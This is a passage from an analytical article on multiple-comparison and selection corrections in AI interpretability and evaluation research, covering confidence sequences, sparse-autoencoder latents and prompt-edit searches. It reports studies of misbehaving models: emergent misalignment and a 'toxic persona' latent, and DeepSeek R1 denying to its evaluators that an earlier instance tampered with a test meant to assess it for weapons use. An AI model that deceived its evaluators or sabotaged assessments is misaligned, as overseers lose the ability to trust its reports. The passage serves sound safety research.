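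Every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen distance of the true average until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the reserved set, as long as the number that use up the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

The constants in the proof are too large to be practical for a safety team. To answer 100 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence and a budget of five, the theorem requires about 28 million reserved runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a separate fresh set for each question would require about 166,000 runs in total. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their experiments than the proof requires, and say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use.

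A simpler version reveals only whether each hypothesis passed, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also restricts its answers to yes or no. Suppose the investigator explores one set of runs freely but learns only pass or fail from the reserved set. A sequence of five tests can then draw only on the 31 possible tests counted above, so a Bonferroni multiplier of 3.15 covers them all. If the investigator stops at the first pass, they reach each later test only by failing all the earlier ones. Only five tests are then possible, and the multiplier falls to 2.58. This argument would not hold if the investigator saw the actual estimates, because those estimates could lead to many more possible next tests.

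### Making the choice less sensitive to the data

Zrnic and Jordan add noise to the choice itself. They call a selection rule η-stable if someone who knew the rule and the true effects, but not the data, could imitate its choices closely enough that, with high probability over the data, no choice is more than *e*^η times as likely under the rule as under the imitation. The researcher then computes an ordinary interval with an error rate of 5% divided by *e*^η, apart from a small allowance for unusual data.

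So *e*^η takes the place of the number of candidates in a Bonferroni correction. A search with η = 3 needs roughly the same correction as a list of 20 candidates, even if the investigator could have proposed millions. In differential privacy, a closely related framework that Dwork and colleagues use, the privacy losses of successive steps add up, even when each step depends on the results of the previous one.

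But stability can require a lot of noise. For the 100 edits in the running example, Zrnic and Jordan's formula with η = 3 adds noise with a typical size of 6.1 points to each estimate before choosing the largest. The chosen edit's interval then extends 8.1 points to either side, compared with 8.7 for Bonferroni. They also cite a correction by Benjamini and colleagues that gives 8.2 points without noise. With η = 1, the interval extends 6.5 points to either side, but the noise is typically 18 points, so the choice is close to random. The method is more useful when the best candidate is far ahead, since the noise then rarely changes the choice.

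It also requires someone to calculate η. That can be done for a program that adds noise to 100 numbers and picks the largest, but not for a person who reads the transcripts and thinks of a possible cause.

### Checking the results while runs come in

An investigator may also check one candidate's results repeatedly and stop when they seem convincing. Suppose a team computes an ordinary 95% interval after every 40 runs, up to 400. Each interval by itself misses the true value in 5% of studies, but at least one of the ten misses it in 19%.

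A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each run, and in at least 95% of studies every one of those intervals contains the true value. The team can therefore stop whenever it likes and report the latest interval. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct sequences that keep narrowing as data accumulate and are less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval. In the running example, a sequence tuned to be as narrow as possible at 400 runs has a half-width of 7.6 points at that stage, compared with 4.9 for the ordinary interval.

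Related mathematics can combine different tests of one explanation. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, in which AI agents design successive tests of a scientific hypothesis. POPPER converts each test's p-value into an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false, and multiplies the scores. It accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 20, which happens to a false hypothesis at most 5% of the time. The agents must design each test without looking at the data it will use, or this guarantee no longer holds. The 5% limit applies to each hypothesis separately, so a team that tested 100 false hypotheses with POPPER could accept about five.

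### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies confidence sequences to causal claims about the inside of a model. The method, CIF, starts by stating exactly which average the claim is about:

θ = E[*Y*(*X*, *I*)],

where *X* is a random input, *I* is a random intervention on the model's internals, and the score *Y* lies between 0 and 1. The researcher has to declare how both *X* and *I* are drawn, because a different set of interventions would give a different θ.

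One kind of claim is that a simpler model reproduces the original's behaviour. The researcher makes corresponding changes inside both models, and fidelity is the share of trials in which their outputs agree. Another kind is that certain components support a behaviour. The researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, copies in those components' activations from a clean prompt, and measures recovery:

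(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Recovery of 1 means that the patch fully restores the clean behaviour.

CIF also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. If they try an intervention three times as often as it would occur under the declared distribution, each of its results counts one third as much, so the weighted average still estimates θ. They still draw a fixed share of interventions from the declared distribution so that no result gets a very large weight.

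CIF can build the confidence sequence with Hoeffding's inequality or a betting method. The betting method tests each possible value of θ by placing imaginary bets against it. If that value is right, the bets are fair and the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 is at most 5%. The 95% interval contains the values against which the bets have not yet won that much. When scores vary little, this interval can be narrower than the one from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for how much they vary.

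Asiaee tested circuits in GPT-2 Small, a language model whose 144 attention heads move information between words. The model had to supply the missing name at the end of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The table shows how many samples the betting method needed to establish that recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

| Heads in the circuit | Estimated recovery | Samples to establish 0.90 | Samples to establish 0.95 |
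|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With Hoeffding's inequality, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 samples to establish 0.90 and had not established 0.95 after 2,000.

Another experiment simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping at most 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each retained unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced with its value from another image, the best simplified network had an estimated fidelity of 0.990, and the betting method took 64 samples to establish that fidelity was at least 0.90. When the chance was 50%, the highest estimated fidelity was 0.689.

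Concentrating on likely failures did not save samples overall. Ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 samples over five trials to show that a poor simplification had fidelity below 0.70, and a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed 118. Showing that a good simplification had fidelity of at least 0.90 took 1,217 samples with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with the sampler that learned from failures.

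### Repeated checking or the best of several?

CIF's basic guarantee covers a researcher who checks one explanation repeatedly, but not one who chooses the best of several. Asiaee states that the guarantee applies to a single quantity specified in advance, and that uncorrected intervals are too optimistic when a researcher scans several components or circuits and picks the best-looking one. Adaptive sampling doesn't change this, because it varies the interventions used to test an explanation while the explanation stays fixed.

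The coverage experiment also fixed one simplified network. Asiaee checked the interval after every 10 samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Over 500 repetitions, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time. This result supports the claim about repeated checking, but the experiment did not test selection.

To cover both, a team can give each of *K* explanations its own confidence sequence with an error rate of 5%/*K*. All the intervals then contain their true values at all times in at least 95% of studies. The team can therefore watch every result, stop testing weak explanations early and report whichever one looks best. The table gives half-widths for the running example at 400 runs per explanation, with each sequence tuned for that number of runs.

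| Explanations | Team looks once, at 400 runs | Team looks whenever it likes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 7.6 points |
| 5 | 6.4 points | 8.9 points |
| 100 | 8.7 points | 10.9 points |

Correcting for selection widens the interval only slightly in CIF too. After 2,000 samples, the Hoeffding interval has a half-width of 0.070 for one circuit, 0.072 when corrected for five and 0.078 when corrected for 144. Correcting for every possible set of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, about 2 × 10⁴³ circuits, would give a half-width of 0.173. An investigator could then study all 2,000 results before choosing a circuit, and an estimated recovery of 0.972 would still establish a true recovery of at least about 0.80. This works only because the investigator can list every allowed explanation in advance.

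If the number of explanations is open-ended, the team can give each new one a smaller share of the 5% and test it only on runs generated after someone proposed it. The *t*-th explanation could get 5%/(*t*(*t* + 1)), since these shares never add up to more than 5%. With 400 runs and one look, the half-width is 7.9 points for the fifth explanation and 11.4 for the hundredth. In *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) call a search "doubly sequential" when data accumulate within each test and new hypotheses keep arriving. They warn that shrinking shares leave later tests with little power. Other methods regain some of the error allowance with each discovery, but they limit the expected proportion of false discoveries instead of the chance of making any. *Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate* (2019) develops a similar approach for confidence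 intervals.

### Freezing the hypothesis

If a team can generate more runs, it is simpler to write down the hypothesis the search produces and then test it on fresh runs. As with a winner from a fixed list, the ordinary interval then needs no correction, so the team doesn't have to calculate η or restrict what the investigator reads.

Hardt (2015) argues in *The reusable holdout* that specifying an experiment in advance is usually too restrictive for modern data analysis. That is a fair objection to fixing the whole investigation before it begins, but here the team fixes only the last step.

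It has to specify more than the suspected cause, though. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers can otherwise adjust after seeing results, including the model version, the number of samples, the measure of success and the rules for excluding runs. It also warns against presenting exploratory prompt changes as if they had been planned. A safety team should therefore record the exact edit, the tasks, the grader and the number of fresh runs before starting.

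## Do claims about a single internal feature need correction?

Searches inside a model can involve far more candidates than searches over prompt edits. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active features out of many thousands or even millions. Each feature, called a latent, has its own direction in the space of activations. Researchers can steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of that direction, then measure how the model's behaviour changes. A published claim about one latent is often about the strongest candidate from a very large search.

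### The toxic persona latent

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran such a search in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wanted to explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset) makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect in GPT-4o, which gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. Wang and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then narrowed down the latents that might be responsible.

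| Latents remaining | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|
| 2.1 million | All latents in the sparse autoencoder |
| 1,000 | Largest average rise in activation after fine-tuning |
| 40 | Most misaligned answers when steering the original GPT-4o at one fixed strength |
| 10 | Most misaligned answers at a strength adapted to each latent |

They used the same 44 prompts throughout, and GPT-4o graded the answers. For each of the 40 latents, they tried 15 strengths and kept the highest one at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. The latent with the strongest effect had ranked tenth by rise in activation. It responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

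Wang and colleagues plot the sizes of these effects but do not state them as numbers. In describing the steering method, they do not say how many answers they graded per prompt, or whether the final scores came from fresh samples or from the test of 15 strengths.

The claim that this latent can cause misalignment is safe if its effect is large. Suppose they graded one answer per prompt, and a useless latent produces a misaligned answer 1% of the time. The luckiest of 1,000 useless latents would then most likely have 4 misaligned answers out of 44, or 9%. Luck could not plausibly produce 50%. The right number of candidates is 1,000, not 2.1 million, because the first cut used activations, which luck in the steered answers does not affect.

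The size of the effect is less certain. If the reported score reuses the answers used to select this latent, it is probably too high because of the winner's curse. Choosing the strength biases the incoherence figure in a similar way. A strength is more likely to qualify when it happens to produce few incoherent answers, so the true rate at the chosen strength may be above 10%. Scoring fresh answers at that strength would correct both figures.

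Wang and colleagues also write that this latent "most strongly controls" emergent misalignment. That claim requires a comparison with the runner-up, and it can only cover the latents they steered. They did not steer latents whose activation hardly rose after fine-tuning, however strong the effects of those latents might have been.

Fresh answers to the same 44 prompts would still leave open whether the latent matters elsewhere. Several other results help with this:

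- On a broader set of 179 prompts, some of which overlapped with the 44, steering with the latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors.
- When the researchers ranked latents by their activations on the fine-tuning data, without using the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent came 58th. The three next strongest latents were also in the top 100, but two of the ten fell out of the top 1,000.
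- Steering the original model with the latent made every bad-advice dataset easier for it to predict, and almost every good-advice dataset harder. This test used neither the 44 prompts nor the grader.

The latent's change in activation also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones perfectly. This result is partly circular because the researchers had selected the latent because its activation rose in nine of those misaligned models. Their later experiments are better evidence. In new models, the latent's activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the models gave any misaligned answers to the 44 prompts.

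They tested the "persona" label on separate data too. In one collection of chats, they noticed that the latent responded to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In a different collection, they found that a jailbreak telling the model to adopt a persona activated the latent more than an ordinary prompt did in 96% of random pairings. That result needs no correction for selection, because they got the idea from the first collection and tested it on the second.

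### Choosing latents by attribution

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out that the latents whose activations change most need not cause the behaviour, so ranking by activation change may miss the most important ones. Steering with all two million latents would take too much compute, so they instead rank the latents by an estimate of each one's effect on a given answer.

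Let *a* be the model's activations at one token of the prompt, *ā* their average over many prompts, and *d* the latent's direction. Let *g* be the gradient of the model's loss on the answer, which indicates how a small change in the activations would change that loss. (The loss is low when the model considers the answer likely.) The latent's attribution is

−(*g*·*d*) × ((*a* − *ā*)·*d*).

The first factor is how strongly a movement along *d* would lower the loss, and the second is how far the activations have moved along *d* from their average. The product approximates how much less likely the answer would become if the researcher reset the activations along *d* to their average. The same gradient works for every latent, so the researcher doesn't have to run the model two million times. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over the prompt's tokens, subtract the attribution for a good answer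 to the same prompt, and average over many such pairs.

They used 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. For each model, they kept the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution, steered with each one and graded the new answers. They did the same with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misbehaving model and an aligned one. The latents chosen by attribution had a larger effect on average. That comparison needs no correction for selecting the strongest latent, because they fixed both lists before generating the steered answers and averaged over all 100 latents in each.

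One latent, which the researchers call "provocative", ranked first by attribution in both cases. It also had the strongest steering effect in both lists, increasing misalignment by 53% in the first case and inappropriate validation by 40% in the second. Each figure is the largest of up to 200 estimates, so it is probably somewhat too high. But if the researchers had planned to report the latent with the highest attribution regardless of the steering results, the unadjusted interval would be valid, because the new answers were not used in that ranking.

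A correction would probably not change the conclusion that the latent has an effect. Suppose 53% meant 53 misaligned answers out of 100, with almost none before steering. The unadjusted interval would then run from 43% to 63%, and a Bonferroni interval for 200 latents from 35% to 71%.

Adding any direction to a model's activations may disturb its answers, so zero is not necessarily the right baseline. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's plots show the typical range of effects for random latents, which is a better baseline. But the fair comparison for the strongest of 200 latents is the strongest of 200 random latents.

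### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, and found some whose activity appeared to predict the emotional situations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar findings from untrained neural networks, whose weights are random. In these networks, maps of which inputs matter can look plausible, sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable latents, and methods for finding circuits and causal structure also produce explanations. The researchers recorded the activations of an untrained BERT, a language model, on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several summaries of the activations had a nominally significant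 correlation with whether a sentence was positive or negative.

A correction for multiple comparisons should remove those weak correlations. It won't help when an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network. Even random weights pass on information about the input, so "terrible" and "wonderful" produce different activations. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, can learn to use that difference.

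Suppose a probe on an untrained network correctly classifies the sentiment of 60% of 4,000 new sentences, half of which are positive. This is 12.6 standard errors above 50%, and even a Bonferroni correction for 2.1 million latents requires only 5.6. The test correctly rejects the null hypothesis that the activations carry no information about sentiment, and more data would only strengthen the result. But the network is untrained, so the result is not evidence that it has learned to recognise sentiment. If a probe on the trained network correctly classifies 62% of another 4,000 sentences, the evidence of learning is the 2-point difference, which is only 1.8 standard errors.

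The remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that for probes, this test eliminates some false discoveries and substantially reduces the apparent effects. Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since a result that beats all 20 has a p-value of 1/21. A team can correct for selection at the same time by repeating its whole search on each randomised network and comparing its strongest result with the strongest from each of those searches. It then needs no further Bonferroni correction, because each of those 20 results came from an equally long search.

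Randomising the whole network doesn't suit every claim. A team could randomise only one block of layers to test whether that block's training matters, or use a partly trained version of the model to test whether a feature appeared late in training.

### A list with few false discoveries

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for a reliable list of latents instead of the single strongest one. The method limits the false discovery rate, which is the proportion of false discoveries in the list, averaged over repetitions of the study. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative and the activations of 32,768 latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model.

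Enkhbayar first kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation. This filter ignores the labels, so a latent can't pass just because it matches them by chance. Enkhbayar then made a knockoff of each remaining latent, a synthetic copy that imitates its correlations with the others. This step doesn't use the labels either, so the knockoffs contain no information about sentiment beyond what the real latents contain.

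Enkhbayar then fitted a single logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs. Each latent's score, *W*, is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient. If a latent adds nothing to what the other 511 reveal about the label, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many useless latents have strongly positive ones. For a 10% false discovery rate, the threshold is the smallest *t* for which

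(1 + number of latents with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of latents with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

The 10% limit holds on average over many studies, so more than 13 of these particular 129 could be false discoveries. The limit also depends on the knockoffs having the same joint distribution as the real activations. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve, but a latent's activation is often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-scoring latents was active in only about 5% of sentences. The procedure also gives no interval for the top latent (score 1.553) and doesn't test whether it is really stronger than the runner-up (1.498).

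The method limits how many useless latents it selects, not how many useful ones it leaves out, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the 512 latents are noise or reflect spurious correlations. Suppose two latents always fire together on negative reviews. Neither adds anything once the other is in the regression, so the method may leave out both, even though both track sentiment. The method may also select a latent only because it correlates with one of the 32,256 that the filter removed.

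Some of the unselected latents may carry information, judging by their scores. The threshold removed all the high positive scores from that group but none of the negative ones, so if the latents were pure noise, their scores would average below zero. The actual average was 0.011. Poorly matched knockoffs could also explain the positive average.

As further support, Enkhbayar reports that the selected latents' average score was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the others. But the selection used those same scores, so some gap was inevitable. If the scores were pure, normally distributed noise, selecting the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2.

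### A significant feature that does almost nothing

The sentiment labels in Enkhbayar's study came from the dataset, not from anything Pythia did. A latent could therefore predict them without affecting the model's behaviour, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method doesn't establish causal importance.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured how far association and causal effect can differ. They studied GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 on tasks such as recalling a country's language or adding numbers. They chose latents using 7,063 prompts and measured the latents' effects using 1,755 other prompts, so luck in the selection could not inflate those effects.

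In one example, Gemma-2-9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A test of association with a 5% false discovery rate had selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent (setting it to zero) raised the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked the example afterwards, using a rule that required a contrast of this kind, so it doesn't show how often such contrasts occur.

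For the broader comparison, they predicted the effect of each ablation with a probe, which fits a line relating the model's output to the latent's activation at the last position in the prompt, and with the gradient, as attribution does. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17–35%.

Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive at the last position, so its figures do not mean that it did worse than chance. When the probe's average prediction for a latent on a task was not negligible, it had the same sign as the gradient's in 217 of 331 cases (66%).

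The probe also overstated the effects. For the latents that passed the association test, the model's typical sensitivity to steering was about 3–5% of what the probe implied. When Guo and colleagues instead chose the latents with the steepest probe slopes, those slopes were typically about 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step. They re-estimated the slopes on the evaluation prompts, so the winner's curse doesn't explain this gap. Their simulations also ruled out sampling noise.

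In a small example from their paper, a model's activations have two coordinates that are always equal, and its output is the second coordinate. The first coordinate therefore predicts the output perfectly. This correlation will survive any correction for multiple comparisons and appear in every new sample. But if a researcher steers the first coordinate alone, the output doesn't change.

More natural prompts cannot fix this, because they always move the two coordinates together, and we can't learn from them what would happen if only one moved. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across natural prompts, the activations' association with the output on those prompts doesn't determine even the sign of the effect without further assumptions about the model.

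Gradients can help a team choose which latents to test, but they do not replace the test because they describe only small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a latent's maximum activation, the gradient predictions became inaccurate for most latents. Guo and colleagues suggest that the confidence sequences in Certified Interventional Fidelity could extend their intervals to interventions chosen during a study. An ablation can miss a real cause because other parts of the network may compensate for the missing latent.

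### Features that point in orthogonal directions

Latents with orthogonal directions, meaning at right angles in the space of activations, wouldn't necessarily give independent estimates, and an autoencoder's latents usually can't all be orthogonal to one another. The GPT-2 autoencoder in Guo and colleagues' study has 24,576 latents in a space of 768 dimensions, which has room for at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions. Wang and colleagues also found that their ten latents had directions more alike than those of random latents.

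But even exactly orthogonal directions don't guarantee independent estimates. In the example with two equal coordinates, the directions are orthogonal but the activations are identical in every run, so the two latents' estimated associations with failure would have the same error. If the activations had a correlation of 0.9 across runs, and the noise in the outcome were independent of them, the errors would also have a correlation of 0.9. The orthogonality in Battey and Reid's method is between columns of data, which can be far from orthogonal even when the features' directions are orthogonal.

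Guo and colleagues measured this overlap for the latents that passed their association test. For a typical latent, variation in the activations along orthogonal directions predicted roughly 99% of their variation along the latent's own direction.

In a steering experiment, the correlation between the errors depends on how the team collects its data. If it generates separate answers for each latent, the errors are correlated only through what the comparisons share, such as a baseline estimated from the same unsteered answers. The angle between the directions does not affect this.

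Even when two directions are orthogonal, their effects may not be additive. If the output is the product of two coordinates, raising the first by one unit changes the output by the current value of the second. So a latent's effect can change when the researcher also steers another latent.

Even if the errors were independent, a team that reported the strongest latent would have to correct for having picked it from many, just as it would with the 100 prompt edits in orthogonal columns.

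## Do claims about a single prompt or prompt edit need correction?

Searches over prompt edits usually involve far fewer candidates than searches over latents, but each edit may get only 10 or 30 runs, so luck can still matter. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a search of this kind. They developed the method, CHIVE, at Anthropic and its fellows programme. It finds unexpected behaviour in a model's answers, mostly to real users' prompts, and tries to explain each behaviour by editing the prompt. There are four steps:

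1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. **Screen.** Another model reads the 30 answers and flags an unexpected behaviour if it occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. The target model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and a separate model applies the yes/no question to every answer.
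4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, from 1 to 10. Karvonen and colleagues keep investigations that score at least 8.

In one investigation, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number by the first value, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit in 26 of 30 runs, and in 1 of 30 after the investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

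### How much luck 30 runs leave

Karvonen and colleagues turn these experiments into claims that a particular edit changes a behaviour. They count a claim as true if the edit moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, count it as false if the edit moved the rate by at most 15, and discard edits in between. An accepted edit need not be the strongest in its investigation, but a lucky measurement makes an edit more likely to pass the 50-point threshold, much as it makes an edit more likely to rank first.

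They used a smaller version for training data, with 10 runs per prompt and 5 to 8 edits. The table shows how much selection could matter at each size. The first row assumes the behaviour's true rate is 50% and no edit affects it. The other two rows assume an edit that cuts the true rate from 80% to 40%.

| | 30 runs, 15 edits | 10 runs, 8 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one useless edit appears to move the rate by 50 points or more | 0.1% | 18% |
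| Chance that the 40-point edit appears to have an effect of 50 points or more | 24% | 41% |
| Its average measured effect when it does | 55 points | 59 points |

With 30 runs, an accepted edit almost certainly does something, although its effect may be smaller than measured. With 10 runs, nearly one in five investigations of useless edits would produce an apparent 50-point effect. Such false positives matter less when training a model on tens of thousands of claims than when quoting one of them. A later paper, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), also uses CHIVE with 10 runs per prompt. Its training data include 1,753 edits that moved the rate by either at least 50 points or at most 10.

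Chance can also hide a real effect. With 30 runs, an edit that truly cuts the rate of a behaviour from 65% to 35% would appear to change it by 15 points or less about 11% of the time, and would then count as having no effect.

For the evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues re-tested the edits on fresh runs. An agent carried out each edit again from a description of its intent, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and they kept the 88–90% of claims that it reproduced. This is a harder test than rerunning the same text, because the new wording may differ. An edit could fail because of that wording, so the failures don't measure the winner's curse. The new runs give a better estimate of the size of one edit's effect than the original runs, though discarding the edits that failed reintroduces a little selection.

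Karvonen and colleagues also bias the baseline by calculating it from the same 30 runs they used to screen the behaviour. Suppose a behaviour's true rate is 20%. It would reach the required 30% about 13% of the time, and the recorded baseline would then average 33%. An edit with no effect would therefore appear, on average, to cut the behaviour by about 13 points. That isn't enough to pass the 50-point threshold, but it would bias any smaller effect reported. Calculating the baseline from another 30 runs of the original prompt would remove the bias.

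In the randomNum investigation, the 83-point drop in the error rate after renaming both parameters is far too large to be luck, but that edit was not clearly the strongest. Renaming both left 1 error in 30 runs, while changing only "min" to "offset" left 2 in 30. Several other renamings also greatly reduced the errors, so the evidence that the names matter doesn't depend on which edit was strongest.

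The agent's written report is less reliable than its measurements. It lists a request to find bugs as evidence against one explanation, although the request cut the error rate from 87% to 43%, a drop of about four standard errors. Karvonen and colleagues base their evaluation on the measured rates and don't treat the written explanations as ground truth.

They used that evaluation to test whether three tools that read a model's activations help an agent predict which edits will work. None of them helped. Across 13 combinations of tool and settings, the largest improvement in AUROC was 0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. AUROC is the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Picking the best of 13 combinations can only make the tools look better, so the negative result needs no correction for that choice.

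### Testing why a model deceived its evaluators

An investigator may care more about what motivated the model than about which edit has the largest effect. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of investigation model forensics. A developer needs a more expensive fix if the model deliberately got around a safeguard than if the model made a mistake.

Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, advised by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, carried out several such investigations in *Model Incrimination* (2026), which covers six environments where AI agents behave in concerning ways. They first form hypotheses by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, then test them by changing the prompt or environment.

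In one environment, DeepSeek R1 takes a simple maths test and finds a note from an earlier instance of itself. According to the note, the earlier instance replaced the original questions with easy ones to stop developers from assessing the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then has to say whether it noticed anything suspicious. It answered "no" in 46.9% of runs, which Singh and Kroiz count as deception.

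R1's deception might have come from sharing the earlier instance's objection to weapons or from staying consistent with its earlier self. To separate these explanations, Singh and Kroiz attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer but kept the reason for it the same. If the objection to weapons were the main cause, this change should have made little difference, but deception fell to 7.4%.

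This is a planned contrast, like edit 37 when the team named it in advance. The two hypotheses determined which conditions to compare, and either result would have been informative. If each condition had 86 runs, the number in one of the control experiments, the unadjusted interval for the 39.5-point drop would be 28 to 51 points.

The protection depends on how the researchers arrived at the final wording. Singh and Kroiz say that they rarely get an edit right on the first try and revise it after reading how the model interpreted it. Revising this way is safe if they decide to revise without looking at the deception rate, but if they stop once the rate fits their hypothesis, they are doing an adaptive search.

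They also single out R1 because its deception rate fell sixfold, while other models' rates fell at most twofold. Correcting for a choice among four models would widen the interval to 24 to 55 points, which would still exclude zero. When they changed the reason for the tampering to surveillance or deprecation, R1 also deceived more for its earlier self than for the whistleblower. That result is better evidence than a correction could provide.

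Selection has a much larger effect on their analysis of individual sentences. They took one deceptive and one honest chain of thought, and restarted R1 50 times from just before and just after each sentence. A sentence's score was the change in how often R1 concealed the tampering. They recorded the three highest-scoring sentences in each chain, and quote three of these six sentences, all of which mention the earlier instance. The highest quoted score is 20.7 points.

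If R1 conceals the tampering about half the time, each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score among 10 sentences with no effect would then average about 15 points, and the highest among 100 about 25, so chance could easily produce a score of 20.7 in a chain of several dozen sentences. The score could still reflect a real effect, because the noise would be smaller at points where R1 almost always or almost never conceals the tampering. Fresh restarts from the same sentence would be needed to tell whether the effect is real.

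Singh and Kroiz acknowledge that two chains is a small sample. In another experiment, they had R1 rewrite every sentence that relied on the earlier instance's identity, and deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. That result doesn't depend on picking the highest-scoring sentence.

### The largest driver depends on the list

Another of their investigations does report the strongest of several edits. The model Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve a company's fundraising email and discovered that the main client was using the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. Kimi warned the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced the rate to 35%, and Singh and Kroiz call ethical concerns the single largest driver of the warnings.

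The reported 70 runs with a warning imply about 108 runs of the original prompt. If each edit also had 108 runs, the unadjusted interval for the 30-point drop would be 17 to 43 points. A Bonferroni correction for seven edits would widen it to 13 to 47. The runner-up edit, removing a sentence about the automated workflow, reduced warnings to 51%. The ethical edit reduced them by 16 points more, a difference of 2.4 standard errors, which passes the two-sided test against the runner-up.

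But changing the email's recipient from the investors to the company's landlords reduced warnings to 11%, a drop of 54 points. Singh and Kroiz analyse recipients separately and leave them out of the ranking. So whether ethical concerns are the largest driver depends on which edits should be ranked, and a correction for selection can't determine that.

*Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments, because nobody knows the model's true motives. Agreement is strong evidence if the researchers report every experiment. If a hypothesis is false and each test has a 5% chance of supporting it, two tests will both support it 0.25% of the time. At least two out of five tests will support it 2.3% of the time, so a team that ran five and reported only the best two would overstate its evidence.

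### What happens when teams choose prompts by benchmark score

The same problem arises when a team tries many prompts on a benchmark and reports the best score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that the team should instead evaluate the search procedure by estimating the average score on new test items of whatever prompt a search with budget *B* returns.

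Their method, SIREN, starts after the search has finished and produced a shortlist of prompts. It repeatedly splits a separate set of test items into two parts. Scores on the first part determine how much weight each prompt gets, and scores on the second part measure performance. SIREN averages the results over the splits and calculates intervals by randomly reweighting the items.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. They report that using SIREN can reverse conclusions about whether a tuned prompt is better than the default.

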